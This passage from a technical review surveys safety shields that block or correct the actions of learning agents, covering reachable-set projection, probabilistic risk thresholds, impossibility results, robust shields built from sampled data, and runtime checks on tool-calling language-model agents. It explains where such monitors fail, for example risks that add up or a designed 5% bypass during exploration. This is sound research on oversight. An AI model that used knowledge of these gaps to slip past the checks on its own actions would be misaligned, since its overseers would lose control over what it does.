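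For each of four simulated tasks, they trained the networks on 1,000 episodes of random actions. Two tasks involved a ball whose velocity the agent set directly, and two involved a spaceship with thrusters. The shielded agents never violated a limit in ten training runs per task. When the training data came from episodes that each repeated a single random action, the networks predicted more accurately but the layer performed worse.

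The layer checks only one step ahead, so these results relied on a margin. In a corridor of width 1, for example, it began correcting the spaceship 0.05 from the walls. A fixed margin is not enough at high speed, because a one-step check still detects the danger too late, as in the example of the car and the wall. The layer showed early on that projection can require almost no computation, but its safety has been tested only in experiments, not proved.

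### Projection with reachable sets

Kochdumper and colleagues look further ahead and account for disturbances. They compute all the states the system could reach under every available command, then work out which commands lead to an obstacle. They represent these states with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points you can reach by starting at a centre and adding several fixed vectors, each multiplied by any factor from −1 to 1.

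In a one-dimensional example, a car starts at 10 m/s and accelerates at 5s m/s² for one second, where the factor s lies between −1 and 1. It travels 10 + 2.5s metres. Because s determines both the commanded acceleration and the resulting position, a limit on position also limits the command. If the car must not hit a wall 11 m away during that second, s can be at most 0.4, which is an acceleration of 2 m/s². If disturbances can shift the car by up to 0.2 m, the limit must hold for the worst shift, so the highest allowed acceleration falls to 1.6 m/s².

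When a vehicle also steers, its position depends on products of factors, and the reachable set can be curved. Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which allow such products. They also measure the distance between commands in terms of the factors. This scales each command by its available range, so the choice of units no longer matters.

Obstacles make the projection harder. A point is outside a polygon if it lies beyond at least one of its sides, so the shield has to choose a side, such as passing the obstacle on the left or on the right. A command halfway between the two may cause a collision. The optimiser represents the choice with variables that can only be 0 or 1, which makes the problem a mixed-integer programme. In the worst case, such problems take very long to solve. To save time, Kochdumper and colleagues often replace the curved sets with simpler ones that contain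 them, which rules out some safe commands.

They tested the shield with a learned driving agent in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The shield assumed that other vehicles obeyed the traffic rules.

| | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 10 | 0 |
| Goals reached | 1,907 (95.35%) | 1,925 (96.25%) |
| Average time to solve the projection | – | 0.043 s |

The shield did not make the agent less successful here, but the agent was already avoiding collisions in 99.5% of scenarios. A harder test used a simulated quadrotor in 100 tunnels full of obstacles, where the shield intervened in 88% of time steps. Its average correction was 1.13 m/s, only 7% smaller than the 1.22 m/s of an earlier shield that looks for a safe command by random sampling. The shield also worked on a physical model racing car about half a metre long, which hit an obstacle without the shield and reached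 its goal with it. Each projection took 0.14 s on the car's own computer.

The basic method, like a predictive filter without a terminal set, guarantees safety only up to its planning horizon, which was 0.8 s in the traffic scenarios. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest requiring each plan to end in a safe stop, or adding a fail-safe planner that takes over when the shield finds no safe command.

### Guaranteeing that a correction exists

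Projection cannot produce a command when the allowed set is empty. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check for this before the system runs. A set of rules is realizable if, for every possible observation and every history the shield might have stored, some action satisfies all the rules. This is stricter than requiring that the rules can be satisfied in some situation. For example, suppose a car must avoid a wall and must not brake harder than 2 m/s². It can satisfy both rules when it is 50 m from the wall, but no command satisfies both when it is 11 m away and moving at 10 m/s.

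Kim and colleagues' main test uses a simulated robot that navigates without a map, using a laser sensor that measures distances in a fixed set of directions. At each step, the robot can turn and then move a short distance. The shield forbids movements that would cause a collision. To keep the robot from getting caught in loops, it also forbids recently used actions in the same place. Kim and colleagues write these rules in LTL modulo theories, restricted to a form in which the present state and action determine everything relevant about the next state. This restriction ensures that the realizability check always finishes.

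With a long enough memory, the rule against repetition may forbid every safe action, leaving the robot with no valid one. Kim and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each of nine combinations of memory length and action-grid size. In the worst combination, the shield ran out of valid actions in 336 episodes. Another combination never failed in testing, but the check showed that it was unrealizable, meaning that the shield could still run out of valid actions.

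They then used a realizable combination with several policies, including a fully trained one and the same policy without its laser data, though the shield could still use the laser. The table gives averages over five sets of 100 runs.

| Shield | Trained policy: success, collisions | Policy without laser data: success, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87%, 3% | 22%, 78% |
| Collision rules | 87%, 0% | 40%, 0% |
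| Collision and repetition rules | 90%, 0% | 47%, 1% |
| Both, with the nearest safe action | 92%, 0% | 69%, 1% |

The last row adds an optimiser that minimises the change in the turning command and ignores the change in forward speed. Success rose from 90% to 92% for the trained policy, which is within the variation between sets of runs, and from 47% to 69% for the policy without laser data. The choice of replacement command probably matters more for the second policy because the shield intervenes much more often.

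The remaining collisions happened because the laser measures distances in only some directions, and the robot hit obstacles in the gaps. Realizability guarantees that an action satisfying the rules exists, but not that the rules cover every danger. In a second environment, where four agents had to cross paths and could observe everything relevant, the shield cut collisions from 35–49% to zero, and success rose from 53–66% to at least 93%. Kim and colleagues' shield cannot yet find corrections in real time, which they list as an open problem.

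### Nearest now, costlier later

Projection minimises the change to the current command without accounting for the later changes this will require. Borquez and colleagues warn that the resulting behaviour can be short-sighted.

Suppose the car is 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and its controller always proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². A least restrictive filter makes no correction for the first 0.67 seconds, by which time the car has reached 11.3 m/s and the edge of the safe set. The filter then has to brake at 5 m/s², a correction of 7 m/s², until the car stops, and then cancel the proposed acceleration to hold it still. Braking steadily at 2.5 m/s² from the start would have stopped the car at the same place after four seconds. Over those four seconds, the squared corrections add up to about 115 for the filter and 81 for steady braking. The filter chose the nearest safe command at every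 moment, but its total squared correction was over 40% larger.

The distance between commands does not measure harm to the task, so a small change to the command can do more harm than a large one. A slight slowdown, for example, may leave a robot stuck behind an obstacle that it would have passed with a sharp turn.

The nominal controller can compensate if it takes the shield into account. Hsu and colleagues review planners that predict when the shield would intervene and choose actions that avoid triggering it. In one experiment, such a planner made a car swerve gently when a radio-controlled car edged toward it, instead of waiting for an abrupt override. This makes shielding somewhat less convenient, because the designer of the nominal controller can no longer ignore safety entirely.

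## Shields that allow a small probability of failure

The safety game doesn't account for how likely events are, so a shield based on it can forbid nearly everything when every action carries some chance of failure. Suppose the car's brakes have a one-in-a-million chance of failing in each 0.1-second cycle, and the car coasts when they fail. The imaginary opponent can make them fail in every cycle, so a moving car counts as unsafe at any distance from the wall. This is true even at 100 m and 10 m/s, where the brakes would have to fail at least 90 times before the car hit the wall. Only states in which the car is parked count as safe, so the shield would never let it set off.

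The usual remedy is to keep the probabilities in the model and tolerate a small risk. Unlike a classical shield, a shield that tolerates some risk cannot give a firm guarantee while being fully permissive.

### Thresholds and horizons

For each action, the shield computes the probability that the system fails within the next h steps (the horizon) if the agent takes this action now and then behaves as safely as possible. It blocks the action if this probability exceeds a threshold ε.

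Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of failing within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is a failure state, and 0 if s is not a failure state and no steps remain. In all other cases,

x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. The sum for a single action is that action's risk, which the shield compares with ε. A program computes the values for one step, then for two, and so on up to h. The running time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

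Suppose the wind diverts the delivery drone 5% of the time. From cell 4A, flying north leads into a building only if the wind diverts the drone, so its one-step risk is 5%. Flying east leads into a building whether or not the wind diverts the drone, so its risk is 100%. The safety game treated these two actions alike, but a shield with a 5% threshold and a one-step horizon allows flying north and blocks flying east.

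The threshold also lets the car move again. At 10 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the car must brake in each of the next 20 cycles, and a single brake failure would cause a crash, so the risk is about 20 in a million. At 9 m, a crash is certain. A shield that tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 therefore intervenes at almost the same distance as one that assumes perfect brakes.

The horizon has to be finite because small risks accumulate. If a drone has an unavoidable 0.1% chance of crashing at every step, it has a 2% chance of crashing within 20 steps and a 63% chance within 1,000. A shield with a 5% threshold would block every action if its horizon were longer than 51 steps. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

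With a short horizon, however, the agent can walk into a state where every action is risky. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) consider a shield that computes risks while the system runs, and recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between neighbouring decision points. In their example, a service robot travelling down a corridor has until the next junction to work out how risky each turning is. The calculation may not finish by then, so the robot must be able to wait at the junction.

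### The windy drone

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect of the threshold with a drone that must deliver a package without hitting a building. Each grid cell has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone that way. The agent trained once without a shield and once with each of three pre-shields, which had a horizon of 20 steps and differed only in their threshold.

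| Shield | Route the agent learned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building | Lower than with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 |
| ε = 0.05 | Between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls | Highest, with faster learning |
| ε = 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls | Highest, with faster learning |
| ε = 0 | Longest, all the way around a building | Lower than with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 |

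Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The zero-risk shield made the drone take a detour to avoid a danger, even though the drone could have kept the risk small without one. The two intermediate shields still allowed a direct route but blocked the most dangerous ones, which left the agent less to explore. Agents with these shields were safer and earned more reward than the unshielded agent, probably because crashes reduce reward. The experiment used a single small grid, so it is evidence that tolerating a little risk can help, but not that it generally does.

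### Acceptable risks that add up

A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. The article illustrates this with a chain of four steps. At each step the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which causes a failure with probability 0.1. The probability of failure over the four steps must be at most 0.1, so the agent can take B only once.

At the first step, the shield allows B, because an agent that takes B once and A from then on has a risk of exactly 0.1. If the agent survives, the shield repeats the calculation at the second step and gets the same answer. The calculation assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step on, but the shield doesn't enforce this. An agent that takes B at all four steps fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Similarly, a drone that took a 3% risk at each of 20 steps would crash on about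 46% of its flights.

The article considers two alternatives. The first is to allow B only if the agent has not taken it before. This meets the requirement, but according to the article, such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they penalise the agent for risks it has already survived. The second is to forbid B altogether, which works in this chain but in other models can block every action even though safe policies exist. The article therefore accepts the flaw and uses a shield that allows any action after which the requirement can still be met.

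That choice is defensible if the threshold is meant to cover only what happens from each state onward. But the operator of a drone fleet cares how many drones crash, which also depends on the risks already taken.

### Thresholds relative to the safest action

A fixed threshold also fails in states where even the safest action exceeds it, since the shield then has nothing to allow. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead. Their shield allows an action if

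δ · (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 10%, the limit is 20%, and if it has a risk of 0.1%, the limit is 0.2%. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something to do. A larger δ makes the shield stricter. If the safest action has no risk at all, the shield allows only riskless actions, however small δ is (unless it is zero), and so behaves like a classical shield.

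Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man with a horizon of ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts, the share rose from 4% to 40%, and with three, from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its score. Looking ten steps ahead, the shield could not keep the ghosts from encircling Pac-Man before it could finish the game.

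They also propose lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it once the agent is moving again. Lowering δ lets the agent take more risk to get moving.

The relative threshold does not stop risks from adding up either. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) use an example that amounts to a journey with three stages. In each of the first two, the agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one that fails with probability 0.1. The third stage fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. An agent that always chooses the safe option has a 10% risk of failure. Taking the risky option once raises this to 19%, and twice to 27.1%.

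Suppose the limit for the whole journey is 20% and δ = 0.5. At the first stage, the careful option has a risk of 10%, and the risky option has a risk of 19% if the agent takes care afterwards. The shield allows the risky option because 19% is less than twice 10%. The same figures apply at the second stage, so the shield allows the risky option again, and the total risk reaches 27.1%, which is above the limit.

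Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation highly likely. They describe a stricter test that assumes the agent will make the worst possible choices later. This test would guarantee that the probability of a violation stays within the limit, but it could leave the agent with no allowed action. Thresholds on single actions are still used. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed threshold where possible. Where no action meets the threshold, it allows only actions whose risk is close to that of the safest one.

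### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The obvious repair is a shield that remembers past risks and keeps the total within a limit. Heck and colleagues proved that this cannot work without a loss of permissiveness. They start from the two standards for classical shields, correctness and minimal interference, and restate them for a limit ν on the probability of failure:

- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded system fails with a probability of at most ν.
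- Strong permissiveness: if a policy already fails with a probability of at most ν, the shield never changes its choices.

When ν is zero, a classical shield meets both standards. For every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state system in which no shield can meet both.

In the simplest case, the probability of failure may be at most 0.5. The agent ends up on the left or the right with equal probability, then chooses between a harmless action and a fatal one that always causes a failure. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one side, whether left or right, fails half the time, which is acceptable. A policy that takes it on both sides always fails.

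Suppose a shield met both standards. It would have to change the reckless policy's choice on at least one side, since otherwise the system would always fail. If it does so on the left, it must also change the choice of the policy that is fatal only on the left, because when chance sends the agent left, the shield observes the same start, turn and proposed action under both policies. But the second policy was acceptable, so the shield is not fully permissive. The same argument applies to the right side.

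The same example works for other limits with different probabilities. For a limit of 10%, the system fails immediately with probability 5%, sends the agent left with probability 5% and right with probability 5%, and otherwise ends safely. A policy that chooses the fatal action on one side fails with a total probability of exactly 10%, and a policy that chooses it on both sides fails with probability 15%.

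The proof relies on the shield observing only the run that happened, while the limit applies to the policy's behaviour across all possible runs. If the shield could inspect the whole policy in advance, it could compute the total risk and decide correctly. A classical shield does not need this information because its limit is zero, so a fatal action on the left is unacceptable whatever the agent would have done on the right. For the same reason, permissions from two correct classical shields can be combined, whereas here combining the two acceptable policies produces the reckless one.

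### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield must therefore rely on an assumption about the branches that did not occur. Heck and colleagues define one shield that uses the best case and another that uses the worst case.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total called the incurred risk:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (risk of the choice at step k − lowest possible risk at step k).

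Here hₖ is the history up to step k, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability of that history given the policy's choices. If the policy chooses at random, the shield needs the policy's action probabilities as well as the chosen action. The budget is the limit ν minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. As long as the incurred risk stays within the budget, the shield changes nothing. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

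In the three-stage journey with a limit of 0.2, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1, which leaves a budget of 0.1. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the first stage to decide between the risky and the careful option. The average risk is half of 0.19 plus half of 0.10, or 0.145. The incurred risk is the difference between this and the lowest achievable risk, or 0.045. This is within the budget, so the shield allows the coin toss.

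The optimistic shield can fail in this example. Suppose the agent always takes the risky option at the second stage, which adds 0.09 to the risk there. If the coin toss selected the risky option at the first stage, the agent reaches the second with probability 0.45, and the total rises by 0.45 × 0.09 to 0.0855. If the toss selected the careful option, the agent reaches the second stage with probability 0.5, and the total rises to 0.09. Both totals are within the budget, so the shield never intervenes. But the policy's failure probability is 0.2305, which exceeds the limit, because each total leaves out the risk the agent would have taken after the other result of the toss.

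The pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It adds up how much each choice lowers this worst-case risk, and leaves the agent's choices unchanged only once the total reduction brings the risk within the limit. In the journey, the worst-case risk is 0.271, so it must fall by at least 0.071 to meet the limit of 0.2. The coin toss lowers it by only 0.0405, to 0.2305, so the shield replaces the toss with the careful option. That lowers the risk by 0.081, and the agent may then take the risky option at the second stage.

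Each shield fully meets one of the two standards. The optimistic shield never changes an acceptable policy, but it guarantees only that the choices made so far could have come from one. The pessimistic shield always keeps the system within the limit, but it may block any policy whose choices so far could have come from an unacceptable one. In the left-or-right example, the optimistic shield allows both fatal actions, so the reckless policy always fails. The pessimistic shield blocks both actions, so none of the allowed probability of failure is used.

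### Saturated shields

Between these extremes, a shield can allow the fatal action on the left and block it on the right. The total risk is then at most 0.5, and allowing anything more would break the limit. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. The same system can have many saturated shields. Another one here allows the fatal action only on the right, and others allow it with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The safety requirement gives no reason to prefer one of them, but the choice can matter a great deal for the task.

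Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one, so they approximate it gradually, using records of what the agent tends to do. The offline construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of earlier runs. For each choice in the log, it computes the highest risk any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice, and adds the choice only if that risk is within the limit. The shield is safe at every step, and the final version agrees with some saturated shield on every choice in the log.

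The order of the log affects the result. If a fatal action on the left comes first, the shield allows it and must then reject the one on the right. A log that begins with useless risks can use up budget that the agent needs later.

The online construction needs no log. It starts with the same cautious shield and adds new choices after each episode, so it blocks a risky action the first time the agent proposes it but may allow it in later episodes. The shield must not change during an episode. Suppose it did, and chance sent the reckless agent to the left. Allowing the fatal action there keeps the risk at 0.5, so the shield would allow it. If chance had sent the agent to the right, the shield would have allowed the fatal action there for the same reason. The agent would therefore always fail, even though each individual shield would be safe.

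Heck and colleagues tested these shields in a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management problem. In each, they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one and a random one, with three limits. The table gives the greedy agent's probability of failure and the share of its choices that the shield allowed, with a limit of 20%. The fixed-margin shield, a variant of the relative threshold, allows any choice whose risk is within a set amount of the lowest possible risk.

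| Shield | Smaller drone task: failures, choices allowed | Larger drone task: failures, choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0%, all | 91.2%, all |
| Classical | 0%, 21% | 0%, 16% |
| Fixed margin | 24.0%, 100% | 13.9%, 92% |
| Optimistic | 24.2%, 100% | 58.6%, 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0%, 21% | 0%, 16% |
| Offline | 20.0%, 66% | 20.0%, 74% |
| Online | 16.0%, 54% | 19.7%, 73% |

The offline and online shields stayed within the limit and allowed about three to five times as many choices as the classical shield. The pessimistic shield was almost as strict as the classical one. The fixed-margin shield did best on the larger task, but that was luck, since it had no effect on the smaller one. In many tests it behaved either like a classical shield or like no shield. The original relative threshold allowed no risky choices in any test, because every environment had a risk-free policy.

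The optimistic shield did worst with the random agent, which failed 73% of the time in the corridor both with and without the shield, despite a limit of 5%. This happened because a random agent spreads its risk over so many possible histories that no single history uses up the budget.

The offline shields in these tests used a million recorded steps, although about 40,000 were usually enough to make them almost as permissive. A variant that considers only the current state, not the history, was more permissive than the offline shield in some of the power-management tests but much stricter in many others. With episodes of 50 steps, the online shield processed at least 700 choices a second on one processor core, compared with at least 2,200 for the classical shield.

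### Letting the agent divide the budget

The impossibility proof assumes that the agent reveals only its current choice. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent state in advance how it will divide the permitted risk. They attach a number q to each state, which is the highest probability of failure still permitted from there. At the start, q equals the overall limit. With each choice of action, the agent also assigns a value of q to every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

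- The average of the new values, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, may not exceed the present q.
- No state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it.

The first condition keeps the total within the limit, and the second ensures that the agent can keep its commitment.

In the left-or-right example, q starts at 0.5. To take the fatal action on the left, an agent assigns 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which average 0.5. The shield then allows the fatal action on the left and blocks it on the right. To take the fatal action on the right, an agent can make the opposite assignment. The same shield can therefore permit either behaviour, depending on the agent's assignment, which no single saturated shield could do.

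Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy learned in this extended model stays within the limit, both during and after training. They also proved that the best such policy earns close to the highest reward any acceptable policy could earn. The size of the gap depends on how accurately the designer has computed the lowest achievable risks. These figures must not be too low, or the agent could make a commitment that it cannot keep. The standard recursion approaches the true values from below, so the researchers use versions of it that also provide upper bounds.

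The method requires an agent that outputs a division of the risk along with each action. A designer can train a new agent to do this, but cannot use the shield unchanged with an existing controller that outputs only actions.

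## When the model behind the shield is uncertain, learned or missing

Every guarantee so far holds only if the model is right. On the wet road described earlier, where the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, the car needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. A shield that assumes a dry road does not brake until the wall is 10 m away, so the car hits it at about 4.5 m/s despite full braking. If the shield assumes a wet road when the road is dry, it intervenes earlier than necessary, which reduces progress but not safety.

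The usual response is to replace the single model with a set of models that very probably contains the true one, and shield against the worst member. For the car, the set might include every braking strength from 4 to 5 m/s², so the shield would require 12.5 m. Data can shrink the set. If test stops showed that the brakes deliver at least 4.8 m/s² today, 10.4 m would be enough.

### Intervals from samples

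In a Markov decision process, the uncertain quantities are the transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues estimate them by sampling in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For each state and action, they count how often each next state follows and turn the count into a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. Suppose the wind diverts the delivery drone on 5% of its flights north from some cell, and the samples happen to show exactly 5%.

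| Flights observed | Flights diverted | 95% interval for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

If a diverted drone always crashes and the shield tolerates a risk of 8%, the shield blocks the flight after 100 observations and allows it after 1,000. In practice it would need more data, because all the intervals in the model have to be correct at once. In a model with 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have only a 0.005% chance of being wrong, so it has to be wider.

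Samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer must either supply the list of possible transitions or assume a minimum probability for each. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 5%, 72 flights that all end in the same cell rule out any other outcome at the confidence level used in the table.

The intervals define a robust MDP, which is a game between the agent and an opponent. The opponent chooses how likely each gust of wind is, within the range that the data allow, whereas in the safety game it could choose any possible gust. The shield computes risks against this opponent. The agent divides its permitted risk as in the budget-dividing shield of the previous section, but the division must stay within the current budget even under the opponent's worst choice of probabilities.

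Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy this shield allows stays within the risk limit under every model in the set. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the best policy the shield allows earns nearly as much as the best safe one, with a gap that shrinks as the intervals narrow. In their experiments, the set contains the true model with 95% confidence. If it does, the system fails with at most the permitted probability, both during and after training. This guarantee no longer applies if misleading samples produced a set that excludes the true model.

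The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, Pacman and a grid world with bombs, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the safety target wherever they could be built. In the slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no policy met the target in the worst case, so no shield could be built. Rewards were low with few samples and approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities as the samples grew. A shield built from the observed proportions without intervals often earned higher rewards, but it frequently missed the safety target when samples were small or moderate.

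Each safety figure comes from three training runs with 15 evaluation episodes each. A policy that failed 1% of the time would usually get through 45 episodes without a failure, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the measurements. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that a clean record can mislead. They selected the five best of more than 250 trained navigation policies, and none of the five had collided in 100 random trials. A verification program, which checks a neural network for all possible inputs, found unsafe behaviour in all five. In another test without a shield, all five collided, at rates between 0.21% and 0.62%.

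### Learning the model and the policy together

A designer needs a simulator or a large stock of earlier data to sample every action in every state, including the fatal ones. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* removes this requirement. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and that the agent must gather all its data while acting in the real environment. A program counts the transitions the agent experiences, and every 1,000 episodes it updates its estimates of the transition probabilities and computes a new shield from them.

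The paper compares several ways of estimating the probabilities. One gives intervals with a statistical guarantee but needs a lot of data. The default method gives intervals that narrow faster but have no guarantee for a finite number of samples. The default shield allows a 5% risk over the next 100 steps.

Before the first update, the intervals are so wide that almost every action looks too risky, so the shield mostly allows only actions close to the safest one. The first update changes the shield sharply, and in three of the five test environments the agent's reward then fell for a while because many actions it had learned to use were no longer available.

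The table shows results from an environment called "gravity", where the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. The figures are averages for the final policies from 100 training runs.

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities, 100-step horizon | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive, 6-step horizon | 24.61 | 47.1% |
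| Adaptive, 100-step horizon | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Adaptive, 200-step horizon | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a horizon of 100 steps, the adaptive shield was about as safe as the one that knew the true probabilities, but not knowing them cut the agent's reward by more than half. In most of the environments, the two shields also led to similar numbers of violations during training.

The horizon also mattered in another environment, where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip into danger at any of 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the more rewarding road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road, and its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

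### When a shield blocks its own evidence

A robust shield blocks an action whose risk might exceed the limit, whether the action has proved dangerous or the agent has hardly tried it. For example, if the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the shield blocks it. If the true risk is 12%, a few hundred trials might reveal this, but the agent cannot carry them out while the action is blocked, so the interval stays wide and the block becomes permanent.

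An optimistic shield avoids this problem by using the lower end of the interval. It would assume that the action above has a 10% risk, and allow it until the data showed that the risk was too high. The drawback is that the agent discovers some dangers by encountering them.

By default, Brorholt and colleagues keep the robust shield but let the agent bypass it on 5% of steps, when it picks a random action from the full list, including those the shield forbids. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had approved one route. It then missed better routes in the gravity environment and in one where an ant has to get around a predator. In some other environments the restriction made little difference, because the first route was good enough. The shield gives no protection on the steps where the agent bypasses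 it, so the bypass is suitable only where an occasional violation during training is acceptable.

Caution can even make the final policy less safe. In a simulation of two aircraft on crossing paths, the default shield left 8.3% of episodes unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and gathers so much data on it that the intervals there become narrow. The route then looks safer than barely explored alternatives, so the shield keeps the agent on it even if one of them is better.

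Updating the shield more often lowered the reward in both the predator and gravity environments, but its effect on safety differed. In the predator environment, updates every 250 episodes gave a reward of −10.74 with 9.7% of episodes unsafe, compared with 6.06 and 4.0% for updates every 2,000 episodes. One possible reason is that an early update confines the agent before it has seen enough. In the gravity environment, less frequent updates raised the share of unsafe episodes from 0% to 8.2%.

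### Certifying a safe set from data

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates the safe set itself. From every state in this set, some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. This is a probabilistic version of the controlled-invariant sets in the first section.

They assume that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions, called features, of the state and action. Only the weights are unknown, so data from one state also help estimate the probabilities at others. Their algorithm, like the safety-game algorithm, removes states in repeated passes until there are none left to remove. On each pass, it estimates the probability of staying in the set from each state, subtracts an allowance for statistical error, and removes the states where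 the result is too low.

If this search uses the same data to choose the set and to judge it, it will tend to keep states that look safe by luck. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore certify a set only by fixing it first and then testing it on fresh data from independent runs. If the set passes, it has the required property with a stated confidence. A shield that keeps updating its set from the same growing dataset has no such certificate.

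They tested the shield on a version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. The car had to stay within position and speed limits. They trained two standard learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, 30 times each with the shield and 30 times each without it.

| | Runs with no violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
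| DQN, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN, shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA, shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The safety gain is far too large to be chance, but the changes in how often the car reached the goal are small enough that they could be. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the shield held SARSA back because the car needs a vigorous run-up, which takes it close to the edge of the safe set. Their method relies on a grid of states, so it suits only systems with few variables.

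### When the shield cannot see the state

A shield with a perfect model still needs to know which state the system is in. Suppose the car's sensors report a distance of 12 m and a speed of 10 m/s, but the distance may be off by 1 m and the speed by 0.5 m/s. In the worst case, the car is 11 m from the wall at 10.5 m/s and needs 11.03 m to stop. The shield therefore has to brake now, even though a car that really was 12 m away at 10 m/s could stop with 2 m to spare.

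In a finite model, the shield can keep a list of every state that fits the observations so far, and allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. Suppose a drone in fog might be in either of two cells. In one, only flying north is safe, and in the other, only flying east. The drone could fly safely if it knew which cell it was in, but no move is safe in both. The shield must keep the drone out of this situation, so the designer has to solve the safety game on sets of states instead of single states. That game can be much larger, since twenty cells can form more than a million sets.

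Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that shields exist for partially observable MDPs, which are models with hidden states, but that these shields also require known transition dynamics wherever safety is at stake. Uncertainty about the state and uncertainty about the model therefore remain largely separate problems in this work.

### Agents that call tools

A language model generates text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out what it writes, for example by searching a database, changing a flight or buying something. No equation of motion describes the effects of these operations, known as tool calls, so the shield's designer has to decide what the basic terms mean.

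*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines the control problem for an agent that acts by producing text. The state is the true condition of the world, such as the balance of a user's bank account. The agent sees only a text description of part of the state, such as a web page, so the problem is partially observable. An action is the text the agent produces, which software turns into a tool call or a physical command. The failure set consists of bad outcomes rather than bad words. For a shopping assistant, it might contain every state in which the user's balance is below their monthly living costs, and the margin would be the balance minus those costs.

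Most existing checks on language model agents block an action without offering a replacement. That is often acceptable when the action is a purchase, but if the model is steering a car toward an obstacle, doing nothing causes a crash.

### Checking actions against written rules

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts from policy documents such as regulations and company handbooks. A language model extracts individual rules and translates them into linear temporal logic. At run time, the system looks up the rules that apply to the proposed action and uses tools to check which of their conditions are true.

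Despite the logical notation, the final decision is statistical. Some extracted rules may be wrong, so each has a weight learned from data. The weights determine how probable a situation is, with higher probabilities for situations that satisfy more of the important rules. The system allows an action if

P(situation with the action) − P(situation without it) ≥ ε,

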